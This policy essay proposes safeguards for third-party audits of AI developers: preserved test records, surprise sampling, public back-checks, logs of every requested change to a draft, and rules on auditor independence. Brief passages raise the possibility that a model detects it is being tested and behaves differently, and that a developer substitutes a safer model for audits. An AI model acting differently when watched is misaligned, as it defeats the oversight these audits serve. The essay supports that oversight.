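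A regulator can also choose bad questions, as the FSA did when it let banks narrow the hedging scheme. Publishing the draft questions and every request to change them would at least show who asked for which changes.

### Evidence: preserved records and surprise samples

The developer would have to record each safety test as it happens, including failed and abandoned runs, and preserve the model version and settings. The auditor would then pick samples from the complete list of tests, without warning the developer. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight "begins too late" without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

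To prove that it hasn't altered a log, a developer could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the file each day, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, so the regulator can check an old log against its fingerprint without having kept a copy of the log. But the fingerprint can't show that the log was complete or truthful to begin with, so auditors also need other sources. For instance, they could pick ten large jobs from the records of the developer's computing cluster and check whether the expected safety tests appear in the log.

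For a released model, the auditor can test without warning through ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't recognize as the auditor's. Southern Water left pipes empty when samples were due, and Carnival sent teams to ships ahead of auditors, which is good evidence that some companies will exploit a predictable check. No one has measured how much surprise sampling would improve an AI audit, and the benefit is especially uncertain if the model can detect that it is being tested.

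Security is the most serious objection to wider access. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But an auditor seldom needs to take the weights away, because it can run its tests in a closed environment on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Notes and copies could also stay on site, in a locked archive that the developer can't open alone, so that officials could still check them.

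A developer that hosts the tests could still substitute a safer model for the one its customers use. The auditor can look for this by giving the same prompts to the test model and the customer model and comparing the answers. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow. Otherwise a developer could benefit from hiding a bad result.

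### What a back-check of an AI audit would look like

A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could re-run some of the auditor's tests. It would go roughly like this:

1. After the auditor files its report, the institute picks 20% of the tests by lot.
2. The developer loads the preserved model version, and the institute confirms that it matches the fingerprint.
3. The institute repeats the tests with the auditor's questions, tools and settings.
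4. It compares the scores, allowing for chance.
5. For a few tests, it also tries its own methods.

Allowing for chance matters more here than it did in measuring chimney dust. Suppose the auditor reports that a model answered 38% of 200 dangerous questions, just under a limit of 40%. If the institute uses 200 new questions of the same difficulty, the two scores will differ by more than 5 points about 30% of the time, and by more than 10 points about 4% of the time, even if both are reported honestly. So a score of 42% on the institute's test wouldn't show that the auditor misreported the result. If each test used 2,000 questions, a gap of more than 5 points would almost never occur by chance.

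The institute may also get a higher score because it is better at drawing out what the model can do. That would matter for safety but wouldn't show that the auditor had lied. A higher score should count against the auditor's honesty only when the institute repeats the audit with the same methods. The institute can use its own methods to test whether the audit was good enough.

Re-reading is the other kind of back-check. The institute could re-read 30 of the 300 records behind an audit's findings to see whether they support those findings. This would expose an auditor who invented or misread evidence, and it works for questions about procedure, such as whether a committee approved a model before its release.

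Some questions have no answer that a second team can measure:

| Audit question | Can another team re-measure it? |
|---|---|
| What did the model score on this test? | Yes, if the developer preserved the model and settings |
| Did the tests take place before release? | Yes, from records made at the time |
| Do the safeguards stop a known set of attacks? | Mostly, if the developer also preserved the safeguards |
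| Does the model behave the same way when it doesn't suspect a test? | Only in part |
| Is 40% a safe limit? | No |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | No |
| Would managers delay a profitable release? | No, until they face the choice |

For the judgments in the last three rows, the regulator could give the same file to a second auditor who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body have a second auditor repeat audits with the same access, and that someone measure how often auditors agree. One disagreement doesn't show which auditor is too lenient. But if a firm reaches the more favorable conclusion on nine of ten files that two auditors judge, chance probably isn't the reason, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in ten flips only about 1% of the time. With so few developers, collecting ten cases could take years, and even then the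 firm might be right.

A successful back-check can also mislead if the original test was poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Re-running a poor test shows that the auditor reported the score correctly, but not whether the model is dangerous.

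### Report: every draft and every requested change

The auditor would send each draft to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and keep a log of every requested change. Suppose a draft reads "the safeguard failed in 12 of 50 attempts", and the developer's lawyer asks to change it to "the safeguard was generally effective". The log would record the request, who made it, any evidence offered, and the auditor's decision. This would help readers of the log distinguish requests like this one from corrections backed by good evidence.

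The New York bank cases show that such requests happen and can change what a regulator learns. No one has tested whether a log would reduce them. The main argument for a log is that it takes little work, since the auditor already has the drafts and only needs to write down the requests.

The duty to log should cover phone calls too, so that hiding one is a clear violation instead of a matter of judgment. A developer might also fear that officials will act on a mistake in an early draft, so the law could bar the regulator from penalizing a developer based on a draft alone. Someone also has to compare the working papers with the report to catch an auditor who softens it without being asked.

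Officials should receive the final report without redactions, and the public should get a version that omits dangerous details and real trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues usefully suggest having the auditor confirm that the public version is fair and having an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions.

Each official who receives the full report is another person who could leak it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act accepts that risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, state attorneys general could opt in to receive all the non-public audit information, so that the federal government isn't "a single point of failure". A developer might reasonably worry about dozens of state offices holding its secrets. Having those offices read the report in a secure room instead of keeping copies would preserve most of the benefit of sharing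 it.

### Liability, rotation and later jobs

An auditor should be liable for knowingly making a false statement or for reporting work it didn't do, but not for an honest judgment that proves wrong, as long as the auditor followed an accepted method and kept its records. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observed in 2024 that independent evaluation may depend on both exposing auditors to liability and protecting researchers from it.

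Brundage and colleagues point out that without some protection, a developer could sue an auditor over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price. But the protection must not go so far that neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results, and this rule would be easy to copy.

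Rotating auditors is less effective on its own than its popularity suggests. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation in testimony ahead of the 2002 US audit reforms, according to Duflo and colleagues, but it didn't become law. Each new auditor also has to learn how the company works. One non-renewable term of about three years, with a proper handover, would reduce this repeated work and remove the hope of reappointment.

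Conflicts of interest that come from jobs are harder to regulate. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluation organizations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation group. While he is evaluating the company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman also considers the standard weak on family ties. India's environmental rules are stricter and bar auditors who have family relationships with a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

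A reasonable rule would stop lead auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. Anyone on the team who receives an offer would have to report it at once and step aside. The drawback is that talented people may avoid auditing, because they change jobs often. The biographical notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, show that one author has since gone to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser to OpenAI. The fee pool could pay lead auditors for part of the waiting period, which would make the ban easier to accept.

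Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. An ordered audit can do so if the law gives the assigned auditor a right to the evidence, because the developer then can't deny access to a firm that criticized it in an earlier audit.

### Pressure from the regulator

Moving control away from the developer gives much of it to the regulator, which may have its own reasons to want a harsh or gentle report. The EY partner who assessed Twitter testified that he felt pressure of this kind from the FTC. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies and increased partisan influence on them. The clearinghouse it proposes would also be federal, so it could face some of the same pressure.

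The log should include the regulator's requests as well as the developer's. Officials should hold the lottery in public, so that nobody can steer a friendly auditor to a favored developer. One body should assign the auditors and another should punish the developers.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees US financial auditors. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. To make it harder to capture, it would have several sources of funding, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and more than one government able to appoint and remove board members. Many of the people who wrote the proposal have an interest in the field's growth because they work for organizations that do or promote AI audits, but this part of the proposal would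 put their own employers under supervision.

It would also add another institution to a system that hardly exists yet, and a determined government could still pressure that institution. The written record is probably the better protection in the short run, because a court or a later legislature can use it to find out who asked for what.

### A minimum version

A state with a law like Illinois's could fix a good deal with four clauses, while developers went on choosing and paying their auditors:

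1. **One term.** An auditor serves for three years and can't serve the same developer again for another three. The developer may not dismiss it without the state's consent, or buy other services from it during the term or for two years afterward.
2. **Full reports.** The auditor sends every draft, the log of requested changes and the unredacted final report to the attorney general and the developer at the same time.
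3. **Open files.** The developer preserves everything the auditor relied on for five years, and officials may inspect it.
4. **Repeat checks.** Each year the state picks part of every audit at random, and a qualified person who didn't work on that audit repeats it at the developer's expense.

The third clause has a precedent in a 2014 FTC case against Consumer Portfolio Services, a car-loan company. Gray found model language there that gave officials "access to the third party monitor's staff, work papers, and other materials".

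Limiting the auditor to a single term achieves part of what a lottery would, without a register or a pool, because the auditor has no renewal to protect. Some incentive to be lenient remains, since a firm known for gentle reports may find it easier to win the next developer's contract. If leniency adds 10 percentage points to the chance of another $8 million contract, it is worth $800,000. With a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $8 million to deter leniency, which is still a large sum but a quarter of the original $32 million.

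If legislators will pass only one clause, it should be the one that gives officials the full audit report. Without it, officials can't tell whether the other rules are working. They also need at least a few staff who understand the report, and a state may have to hire them.

### A full version

| Control point | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer chooses, for one term | Public lottery from a register, for one term |
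| Payment | Developer pays | Levy into a central fee pool that pays set rates |
| Scope | The developer's framework and public claims | Regulator's questions, plus anything the auditor adds |
| Evidence | Developer preserves what the auditor used | Developer preserves every test, and the auditor samples without warning |
| Report | Drafts, log and full report go to the state | Same, plus arbitration over redactions |
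| Checks on the auditor | Yearly repeat of a random part of each audit | Public institute back-checks 20% of tests, with double readings of major judgments |

The full version needs a well-funded public institute. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, compared with its current $15 million. That money would also have to pay for standards and licensing, so back-checks might need their own share of the levy.

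The parts can be introduced in stages. Developers should first be required to preserve records, because nobody can re-run a test on a deleted model version. Back-checks could follow while developers still choose their auditors, to show how accurate audits were before the lottery. The lottery and the pool could start, perhaps with the largest developers, once the register has enough competent firms.

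Passing the audit should not protect a developer from lawsuits or enforcement under either version. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. If a favorable report also gave developers legal protection, they would gain far more from a lenient auditor, and $8 million in fees would be a small part of what was at stake.
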